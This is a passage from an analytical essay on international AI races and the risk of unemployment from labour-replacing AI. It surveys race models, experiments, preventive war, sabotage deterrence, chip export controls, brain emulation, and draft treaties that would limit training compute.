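*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies. In its model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

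### Luck, and the option to wait

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Real research involves luck, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds it to the model. A number called decisiveness sets how much a lead matters. A state that scores 0.1 above its rival wins 52 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6, and 99 per cent if it is 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches D/e, its value in the original model.

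When luck matters more, cutting corners does less to help a state win, so both states are usually more careful. Luck also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous than secrecy does only if decisiveness, which is higher when luck matters less, is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

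They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. As success looked more certain, American scientists became secretive and the government spent heavily. This fits the model, but the outbreak of a world war would also explain much of it. Doubt about a technology may make a treaty harder to reach even as it calms the race. *A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) proposes that uncertainty and unequal capacities together create a severe collective action problem for new technologies.

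Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) add the option of waiting in their draft paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed: International Races for Risky Technologies*. In their model, two states learn about a technology in steps that come at random, and each can see how much the other knows. In every period, a state can deploy a version of the technology or wait until it understands it better. Deployment may win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster for both. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

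Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than one in which the laggard is behind but still has a fair chance of winning, whereas Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a smaller lead always means less safety. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, each attempt by the laggard carries an 11 per cent risk of disaster while it is behind. Once it catches up, it can field something just as powerful at a 1 per cent risk, so it has less reason to gamble. Catching up reduces the danger only when enmity is high. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits while it is behind, and the danger rises if it catches up.

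They also find that making a technology safer can raise the total risk, because even a small improvement can lead states to deploy something they would otherwise have left alone. In an example with low enmity, neither state uses its most powerful version if each use carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster. Below about 17 per cent, both use it at every stage. These results describe the least dangerous stable outcome in each case, and real rivals might do worse.

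The option to wait seems realistic for labour-replacing AI, because a government can delay permission until it has set up, for example, a tax on the copies or a scheme to support the people they replace. A country that is level with its rival might take the time to set these up, while one that is behind might skip them. But in all three models, greater enmity never makes a race safer, which is probably the most dependable result in this literature.

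### When the harm is unemployment

A disaster in these models harms every country, whoever causes it, whereas unemployment begins in the country that permits the software. Some military risks also fall mainly on the state that takes them. In the Second World War, accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people while the American armed forces were rapidly adopting new kinds of aircraft. Stafford and colleagues give this example when they consider such risks. Their main results still hold, but states have one less reason to hurry, because nobody needs to win quickly just to stop a reckless rival from endangering everyone.

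The precipice model also becomes milder. Let *s* now stand for the share of the prize that remains after the winner has counted the harm to its own workers. A follower that stands aside has no such harm to count, so it gets 1 − e whatever the leader does. It overtakes only if s − D is greater than 1 − e, which lets the leader choose

s = 1 − e + D,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can protect its workers at a level of 0.7, whereas it could afford a safety level of only 0.4 when the harm was shared. The reason is that a follower facing a shared disaster is already in danger from the leader's haste, so it has less to lose by being hasty too. If enmity is 1, however, the answer is 0.2 in both cases. A government that regards defeat as the worst possible outcome will sacrifice its workers as readily as it would risk a disaster.

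A country that restricts labour-replacing AI alone protects its workers only until competition from abroad reaches them. In the two-country example, such a country still suffered a quarter of the harm (1 unit out of 4). The table shows what happens as that share grows, for a government with a weight of 3.

| Share of the harm that arrives from abroad | How sure the government must be that its rival will restrict |
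|---|---|
| 25% | It restricts regardless |
| 50% | 22% |
| 75% | 42% |
| 100% | 53% |

A country might therefore begin with a ban that makes sense whatever its rival does, but need the rival's cooperation to sustain it a few years later. Competition would reach people who work in person last, so a government that answered mainly to them could keep the ban longer. The taxes and licensing rules described earlier could also delay competition for workers who serve domestic customers.

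Unlike a disaster, unemployment is gradual and visible, so a government can watch what happens to workers in a country that permits labour-replacing AI before deciding whether to permit it too. If those workers do badly and protest, other governments may give more weight to their own workers. But voters will also see the permitting country's growth.

### People and language models in a simulated race

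Until recently there was little direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people recruited online. Each person played a company and chose in every round between "Safe" development, which moved it forward one step, and "Unsafe" development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more. A race lasted nine rounds on average.

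The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 but might then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Because the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, the experiment resembles unemployment more than a shared disaster.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and the results supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60 per cent as when it was 90 per cent, and people who were cautious in a separate gambling task were not noticeably more cautious in the race. In later exploratory analyses, the best predictor of a player's choices was the rival's behaviour. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high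 if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It was also absent among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. Players responded to their rivals as one would expect in an assurance game, where each side's restraint depends on the other's. But they were individuals playing for a small sum, and none had to answer to displaced workers.

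*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) also tested seven language models in this game, with two to five players, and found no consistent effect of adding competitors. Some models could repeat the rules but failed to track the state of the race, and presenting the same game differently could change their choices. Such simulations are therefore poor evidence of what governments would do, or for or against the prediction that more teams make a race more dangerous.

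### Does talk of a race create one?

Some critics think that calling AI development a race adds to the danger. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that, even if nobody was seriously racing yet, the rhetoric could make cooperation harder and encourage people to cut corners. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), even some people who believe that powerful AI can be developed safely worry that treating it as a race will push its makers into dangerous choices.

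Talk can have this effect in the assurance game above, where each government restricts if it thinks the chance that the other will restrict is above 40 per cent. Suppose both put that chance at 60 per cent, and a year of speeches about an unstoppable rival lowers both estimates to 30 per cent. Both then permit, and each takes the other's decision as proof that the speeches were right. In the prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would change nothing because both would have permitted anyway. Talk may also increase enmity. In the precipice model with a lead of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the leader's safety from 1 to 0.4.

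The missile race of the 1950s shows how a country's mistaken belief that it is behind can speed up a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount. By the time it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000, so the belief that it was behind can't have been the only reason for building them.

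The critics' evidence about AI is less direct. Axios describes Intelligence Rising, a board game in which people play government leaders and company executives. Its developers reported that a race generally emerges between the firms, which emphasise safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Since the players start out as competitors, the game shows that people in that position race readily, but not that talk of a race made them competitors.

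People who speak of a race can also point to real competitors. When the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Roussel and colleagues report that the think tank cited the head of Alibaba, who had just announced a plan to pursue superintelligence and investments of over $53 billion. That investment was real whether or not anyone mentioned it, but one company's plan is weak evidence that China's government would refuse to restrict the technology if the United States did.

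A country's willingness to hold back in a race depends largely on domestic politics. In the precipice model, it is often dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In the assurance game, a government that knew displaced workers were putting heavy pressure on its rival's government would have good reason to expect restraint, and could more safely hold back itself. Reports on a rival's chips and data centres reveal little about that pressure, and governments may mainly learn from them how close the race is.

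## Could rivals stop a permitting country by force or by denying it chips?

A government that expects to lose a race can try to stop the leader instead of speeding up. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) uses the standard definition of preventive war, in which a state fights because fighting now looks better than fighting later. In pre-emption, the attacker believes the other side is about to strike. International law may allow pre-emption but usually forbids preventive war. Sabotaging the leader or denying it chips serves the same purpose as preventive war, with smaller losses.

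### Why a rising country can't buy off its rival

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so some peaceful division should suit both better. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries sometimes fail to agree on one. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A country that is about to become much stronger can promise to be generous later, but nobody can hold it to that promise.

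Suppose two countries divide territory and influence worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total (all figures are invented). The established power has a 60 per cent chance of winning everything if it fights now, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 10. Fighting is worth 50 to the established power and 30 to its rival, so both would prefer a peaceful division of 55 and 45.

The rival now permits labour-replacing AI, and within a year the established power's chance of winning a war will fall to 20 per cent. By then 90 of the 100 will be left, so fighting will be worth only 8 to the established power (20 per cent of 90, minus 10), and the rival will have no reason to leave it more than that. Even if the rival hands over everything in the first year, waiting is worth at most 18 (10 from that year plus the later 8), so the established power attacks now.

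If *p* is the established power's chance of winning now and *q* its chance a year from now, it attacks when

90(p − q) > 10(1 − p).

With *p* at 60 per cent, the established power attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than 4.4 percentage points in a year. It can accept a slower decline because the rival can compensate it for each year's loss out of the rival's own share for that year. The table assumes that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two countries' combined output, and that the established power grows by 3 per cent a year.

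| Growth of the permitting country | Fall in its rival's chance of winning, first year | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 6% a year | 0.7 points | No |
| 20% a year | 3.7 points | No |
| Doubles every year | 16.4 points | Yes |
| Doubles every month | Nearly 60 points | Yes |

A rival growing at 20 per cent a year would eventually leave the established power far behind, but in this model that never leads to war. War becomes a danger when the rival grows so fast that no payment it can make this year would make up for what the established power loses by next year.

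Nobody knows in advance which row of the table applies. If a government expects annual growth of either 6 per cent or 100 per cent, it attacks when it puts the chance of 100 per cent growth above about 24 per cent, and otherwise waits. Uncertainty can therefore push a government towards either attacking or waiting. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* reaches the same conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means much the same as labour-replacing AI. Doubt about what AGI will do might make the pressure to act early especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

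### Would anyone attack a nuclear power?

In the example a war costs 10. If it cost 70, attacking would be worth −10, and the established power would do better to accept whatever its rival left it. Fearon thinks nuclear-armed countries are in roughly this position. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even massive growth from AGI would give a country no meaningful ability to take territory from a nuclear-armed opponent.

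Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by running a risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if its economy is much smaller. A country could escape this only with a first strike that destroyed all of its opponent's weapons or with a nearly perfect defence. He doubts that AGI could provide either. A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right together, with no chance to test the whole plan, and the opponent could add decoys, move its weapons or find other ways to deliver them.

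If he is right, a nuclear-armed country has little military reason to attack a permitting country, and a permitting country with nuclear weapons has little reason to fear invasion. His argument does not show that invasion is unlikely for countries without nuclear weapons, or for marginal territory that a nuclear power might not risk a nuclear war to keep. It also depends on governments agreeing with him. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, points out in another chapter of the collection that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, even if they are wrong.

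Some influential people expect AI to overturn nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that it might reveal the positions of submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence work. They fear that the leading state could gain a "strategic monopoly" and leave its rivals at its mercy. They also mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack, although both rivals were about to become much harder to threaten.

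In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and judged the absolute probability of preventive war to be low. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The paper's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both judgements. Both rest on argument, because there are no past cases to study. The comparison makes sense, though, because a country with a monopoly knows what it has to lose and may have better weapons, whereas a country without one would have to attack a stronger opponent on the basis of a forecast. A permitting country might therefore be more likely to launch a preventive attack than to suffer one.

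Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, concluded from the RAND study that people who explain powerful AI to governments may make an attack more likely, because the danger depends on leaders believing in the technology. Keeping governments ignorant seems worse, and probably isn't possible once a neighbour's economy is doubling every year.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Sabotage demands much less of a country than war does, and it might not lead to war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a theory of deterrence on this, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tries to build superintelligence by itself, they argue, it could lose control of the system and endanger every country, or keep control and dominate its rivals. The rivals can accept neither outcome, so they would disable the project before it was complete.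 They would start with espionage and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks if those failed, and bomb data centres only as a late resort. A government that expected this response would have no reason to start the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard MAIM as the default because it needs no treaty. Each state only has to recognise that the others are able and willing to act. They argue that protecting a large data centre by building it underground would be impractical. It would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and a foreign government could still recruit its staff. They don't expect the stand-off to last for decades. In the meantime, states that want more capable AI would have a reason to accept inspections, because inspections would make sabotage less likely.

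Critics doubt that rivals could see enough to know when to act. Mueller thinks outsiders will find it hard to track progress towards AGI precisely. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which collects arguments for and against MAIM's premises, includes the question of whether China could track American projects. It also notes that private companies make many of the key decisions in the United States, so a warning to the government may not reach the people who make them. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, expect secrets to leak, because they think protecting an AI company against a superpower's spies could take years and would mean losing many of its foreign researchers. Spies may well be able to confirm that a project exists, but it would be harder for them to judge how close it is to success, because even its own researchers may not know.

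It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to announce how they would respond to each kind of provocation, and to use inspections to separate destabilising projects from ordinary AI services. Until these measures work, a project is at risk of attack if even one rival thinks it too dangerous. Suppose four rivals each have an independent 5 per cent chance a year of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one. The chance that at least one does so is then 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19 per cent a year.

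Even if nobody made mistakes, MAIM would be hard to apply to labour-replacing AI. A data centre running thousands of copies of an AI lawyer would presumably count as an ordinary service, and so would not be a target. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also expect automated labour to become a source of national power, which would depend on how many chips a country had to run it on. A government that feared its neighbour's growth would have to threaten sabotage over ordinary commerce, and other governments would find that much harder to accept than a threat against a secret superintelligence project.

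Trained software is also hard to destroy, because its owner can keep copies anywhere. Sabotage at a single site might ruin a training run, but after training, an attack on some of the machines leaves copies elsewhere intact. To stop copies already at work, a rival would have to disable much of the country's computing, which its government would surely treat as an act of war. For a future in which AI needs fewer or less centralised machines, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could check a site without revealing its secrets, though they admit the idea is speculative. The host country would have to let the inspectors in, so this is closer to a negotiated limit than to deterrence by sabotage.

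Perhaps the most serious worry is that sabotage will lead to war. MAIM requires a state to attack a rival in peacetime, possibly one with nuclear weapons, whereas mutual assured destruction required a state to use its weapons only if the other side attacked first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects a system in which great powers threaten one another with attack, and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states limit the danger by placing data centres far from cities, agreeing in advance on what each level of attack means, and developing cyberattacks so that they don't need to use missiles.

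The victim of a small attack may not know who was responsible and is unlikely to start a war over it. Mueller points out that some attacks on AI would also be very cheap, so a government might try them even with a small chance of success. By the earlier inequality for prevention, an attempt with a 10 per cent chance of averting a loss of 10 is worthwhile if it costs less than 1. Such attacks could become routine without deterring anyone.

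Not every laggard would want to stop the leader, however. Mueller thinks China might prefer to let the United States go first, steal what it can and use the technology more effectively. A successful attack would then deprive China of something it hoped to copy.

In 2026 RAND published a strategy called AGI Rideout. It calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. If permitting countries follow this advice, sabotage will become less effective and rivals will have less reason to attempt it.

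### What strikes on nuclear programmes achieved

No government is known to have bombed another country's data centres to stop it from developing AI, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was about to start operating. The Israeli government said Iraq would have used it to make plutonium for bombs.

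*Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's study of Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid backfired. In her account, Iraq had no real weapons programme in 1981, and the reactor was poorly suited to starting one, partly because it would have been under international inspection. After the raid, Saddam Hussein secretly began a much larger effort to enrich uranium, which had brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapon by 1991. Defenders of the raid reply that the new route was slower and harder, and that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War and subsequent inspections ended the programme. Both accounts could be correct if the raid closed off one route and made Iraq more determined to find another.

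In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, commanders and scientists, and American bombers then struck three nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites, but a leaked early assessment by the American military's intelligence agency estimated that they had set Iran's nuclear programme back by a few months. The Pentagon's public estimate in July was one to two years. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapons grade. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency after the strikes, and for the rest of the year the agency could not verify where that uranium was. The attacks destroyed a lot of equipment and killed people who knew how to use it, but they also left the attackers knowing less about what remained.

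Covert sabotage has a similar record. Stuxnet, a computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent for MAIM, probably destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

A delay can still be valuable. If a permitting country starts level with its rival and grows by 20 per cent a year, a two-year delay would mean it took 12.5 years instead of 10.5 to build a fivefold lead. If its output doubled every year, the same delay would lengthen the time from 2.4 years to 4.4, giving the rival nearly twice as long to catch up or negotiate. But labour-replacing AI, unlike a bomb programme, earns money from the start, so its owners would want to rebuild even if their government had lost interest.

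Israel was also much stronger in the air than Iraq or Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. The United States and China, the countries closest to building labour-replacing AI, both have nuclear weapons. Preventive strikes therefore seem a realistic threat only to a smaller permitting country without a powerful ally.

### Denying chips

The AI chip industry is unusually concentrated. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. If the American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments acted together, they could stop almost any other country from buying new AI chips.

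Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips to enriched uranium and want governments to know where each one is. Sellers would need licences, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they should be. A chip could also verify its rough location or need regular authorisation to keep working, so that its supplier could disable it from abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues intend these controls mainly for terrorists and small hostile states, and rely on deterrence between the great powers. But a supplier that could disable chips abroad could also disable those of a permitting country. In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes making access to new chips depend on keeping agreed safety standards. He suggests ending exports or switching off hardware if cheating is confirmed.

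American export controls on China are the main test so far. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines there. Chinese developers have felt the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In June 2025 an American official estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year, while Nvidia sells millions.

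The controls have leaked and changed repeatedly. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought somewhere between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, allowed it again in return for a share of the revenue, and in December agreed to allow sales of a stronger one. The Chinese government has discouraged firms from buying American chips so that they will buy Chinese ones. By August 2026 Nvidia's sales forecast assumed no data-centre revenue from China, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*. It is hard to say how much of that is due to American policy and how much to Chinese policy. Like Iraq after the bombing of Osirak, China has responded by building what it could no longer buy,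 although nobody knows how much of this it would have done anyway.

Chinese AI has stayed fairly close to the American frontier despite the controls. China's leading AI companies release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind. In September 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* reported that Xiaomi's new model scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the highest of the open-weight models compared. The overall leader that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. A gap in points can't be converted precisely into months, but this one doesn't look like a lead that would last for decades.

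If open-weight models become able to do whole jobs, no government will be able to keep the software from a permitting country. Chips would still limit how many copies the country could run. In the example of the wage earner and the shareholder, 2,400 copies raised the income left over for people from $10 million to $26 million. With chips for only 240 copies, output would be about $18.4 million, which would leave people $16 million after running costs of $2.4 million. An embargo that removed nine tenths of the chips would therefore remove only about 62 per cent of the gain, because the first copies add the most. It would also help the country's wage earners, whose pay would fall to about $27,000 instead of $10,000.

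Denying chips would work best against a country that imports all its chips and has no stockpile. It would work slowly, since existing chips keep running for years, although they fall further behind each new generation. China can make its own chips, though so far not enough. If the United States were the permitting country, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to refuse to supply the ally they depend on for defence.

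### If the workers are emulations

The effectiveness of sabotage and chip controls depends on computer security, which may matter even more for brain emulations. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could reliably control their computers' processing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if thieves could easily take it. With such theft, a country under a chip embargo could run its emulated workers on other people's computers, and an attacker could seize a workforce instead of bombing it. Sharing emulation technology openly would make the world safer if computers were secure, but perhaps more dangerous if they were not. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour openness.

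They also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Hanson made a similar argument against bans in 1994, and it applies equally to delaying emulation by force.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) challenges the idea that nuclear weapons would keep the peace. He expects competition to favour groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. An emulation that sees a copy made last night as a continuation of itself may not much mind being deleted. A group could test copies for loyalty, keep the most reliable one on file, and replace each working copy with a fresh one before its views could change.

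Shulman then imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. People who care about their own survival would find that appalling, but a society of loyal copies could treat the deaths as ordinary deletion and replace the dead as it built new hardware with the spoils of war. In the earlier bargaining example, this would lower the cost of war from 70 back towards 10. He adds that the economy of a country with such groups might double every few weeks, which would put it in the bottom row of the table, where its rivals have most reason to attack early. The rivals might also drop their own restrictions to keep up, or find that the leader was strong enough to disarm them.

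Hanson replied on his blog, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that Shulman underestimates how hard it is to maintain shared values. In both nature and human organisations, loyalty is strong in small groups and much weaker in large ones. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, so their values may drift apart. A group that keeps going back to a single saved copy avoids this drift but loses much of what the other copies have learned, so it would innovate less. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the gains from cooperation with fewer drawbacks. He says Shulman has shown at most that organisations of ems would be somewhat larger than today's, and he sees no reason to expect one that spans a civilisation.

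Hanson's reply works better against Shulman's larger forecast than against the example of the two powers. He accepts that many copies of one highly trained worker would agree on values more easily, and an army could be made up of such copies even if the rest of society didn't share their outlook. But an army willing to die wouldn't be enough to make nuclear retaliation acceptable. As long as humans or self-interested ems governed the country, they would count their own deaths and those of their families. Retaliation would also destroy the power stations and chip factories that the surviving copies would need to replace those lost.

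## Could rivals agree to restrict labour-replacing AI and keep the agreement?

Neither the United States nor China could safely bomb the other's data centres, and chip controls slow a rival without stopping it. If one of them wants the other to restrict labour-replacing AI, it will probably have to accept the same restriction. An agreement would need a limit that both define in the same way, and it would have to bind any other country that could take over the restricted work. Each country would need a way to check that the others were complying, and a country that cheated would have to lose more than it gained.

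A rival's response can sometimes deter a country from breaking an agreement. In the two-country game, governments that gave workers' losses a weight of 1 both permitted the software, although each would have done better if both had restricted it. If the same payoffs recur every year, a country that breaks an agreement to restrict gets 1 instead of 0 in the first year. Its rival then permits the software too, and both get −2 in every later year. Even a government that looks only two years ahead would prefer to keep the agreement.

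This works only if the rival can catch up within a year. If catching up took five years, the country that broke the agreement would gain 5 before it lost anything, and would stay ahead on balance until midway through the eighth year. A government with an election in four years might accept that. If the lead became permanent, the rival's response would never hurt the country that broke the agreement.

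Secret cheating needs a separate calculation. Suppose a cheat gains *g* a year, inspectors have a chance *q* of catching it each year, and a country they catch pays a penalty *F* and goes back to complying. It can expect to cheat for 1/q years, so cheating is unprofitable only if

F > g/q.

If a country gains 1 a year by breaking the agreement and inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of noticing, any penalty above 2 is enough to deter it. If their chance is 5 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 20, and other governments may not be willing to impose one that large.

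### Counting operations and counting workers

Arms control agreements tend to limit what inspectors can count. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers each had, which satellites could see. They did not limit warheads, and over the following years both sides fitted more of them to each missile.

For AI, the easiest thing to count is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A large training run needs a great deal of power and thousands of specialised chips working together, often for weeks. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has can calculate the maximum number of operations it could have performed, without needing to read any of its software. For example, 1,000 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second can perform at most 8.6 × 10^22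 a day, so they need about 12 days to reach 10^24.

A firm can replace a worker with a model that already exists, and the chips do the same kind of work whether the model drafts a contract alone or helps a lawyer draft it. The firm may not dismiss anyone, and may instead leave the job unfilled when the lawyer retires. To enforce a limit on replacing workers, a foreign government would need the firm's employment records and an agreed estimate of how many people it would have employed without the software.

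Running the software also takes far fewer chips in one place. A copy in the wage earner's country costs $5 an hour, enough to rent two and a half processors at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. Sixteen processors running day and night would do the work of about 28 people who each work 2,000 hours a year, and could fit in a law firm's back room.

A cap on each country's total stock of chips would be a more practical limit. On the same assumptions, replacing a million workers would take about 570,000 chips, which would be hard to hide. But the cap would also restrict medical research, weather forecasting and everything else that runs on the same chips. It would also need regular tightening, because better software lets each chip do more work. If the number of chips needed to replace each worker fell by two thirds a year, 570,000 chips could do the work of 27 million people after three years.

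### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four members of MIRI's technical governance team, is one of the most detailed proposals for a treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

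The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the draft would ban a new run of that size.

Governments that already use compute thresholds have set them higher, and mostly use them to decide which models to scrutinise. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), puts the reference point in South Korean and Chinese rules at roughly 10^26.

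The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each threshold if each performed 10^15 useful operations a second.

| Threshold | Operations | Consequence | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, lower | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | 1 week |
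| MIRI draft, upper | 10^24 | Ban | 2 years |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Extra safety duties | 20 years |
| South Korea and China | About 10^26 | Closer scrutiny | 200 years |

Fixed thresholds lose their effect as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would match one of about 8 × 10^25 today. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress. The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues say research bans are normally a bad idea, but they think that without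 one, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

The governments would first have to find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, tips from employees, surprise inspections and espionage. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips to check whether they were training new models or running old ones, until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could do this. To enforce the research ban, inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

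Under the draft, the United States and China could each gather their own intelligence about the other, so neither would have to trust the other's inspectors. Both would sit on an executive council that governs the agreement, and other powerful states might join the council later.

Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. If one of them pursued superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Countries that joined might receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The Montreal Protocol also combined penalties and benefits, but it did not provide for disabling factories.

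Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, exposing secrets to inspectors and hurting investors. They write that the political will for it doesn't exist yet, and propose building up to the agreement in stages. Because chips would remain in place, a country that left the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would lengthen the time needed to perhaps a decade or more, but people would lose the AI they already use.

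For workers, the timing of such an agreement matters most. It might prevent AI that could do whole jobs, as a side effect, if it took effect before anyone had trained such AI, but after that owners could keep making copies, as they could under the similar regime in *The Closing Window*. Scher and colleagues explain that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures. The same would apply to a model whose only harm was to lower wages. They list mass unemployment among the other risks that a halt would reduce, and suggest that leaders could make progress on that risk a condition for lifting the halt.

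### The case against global control

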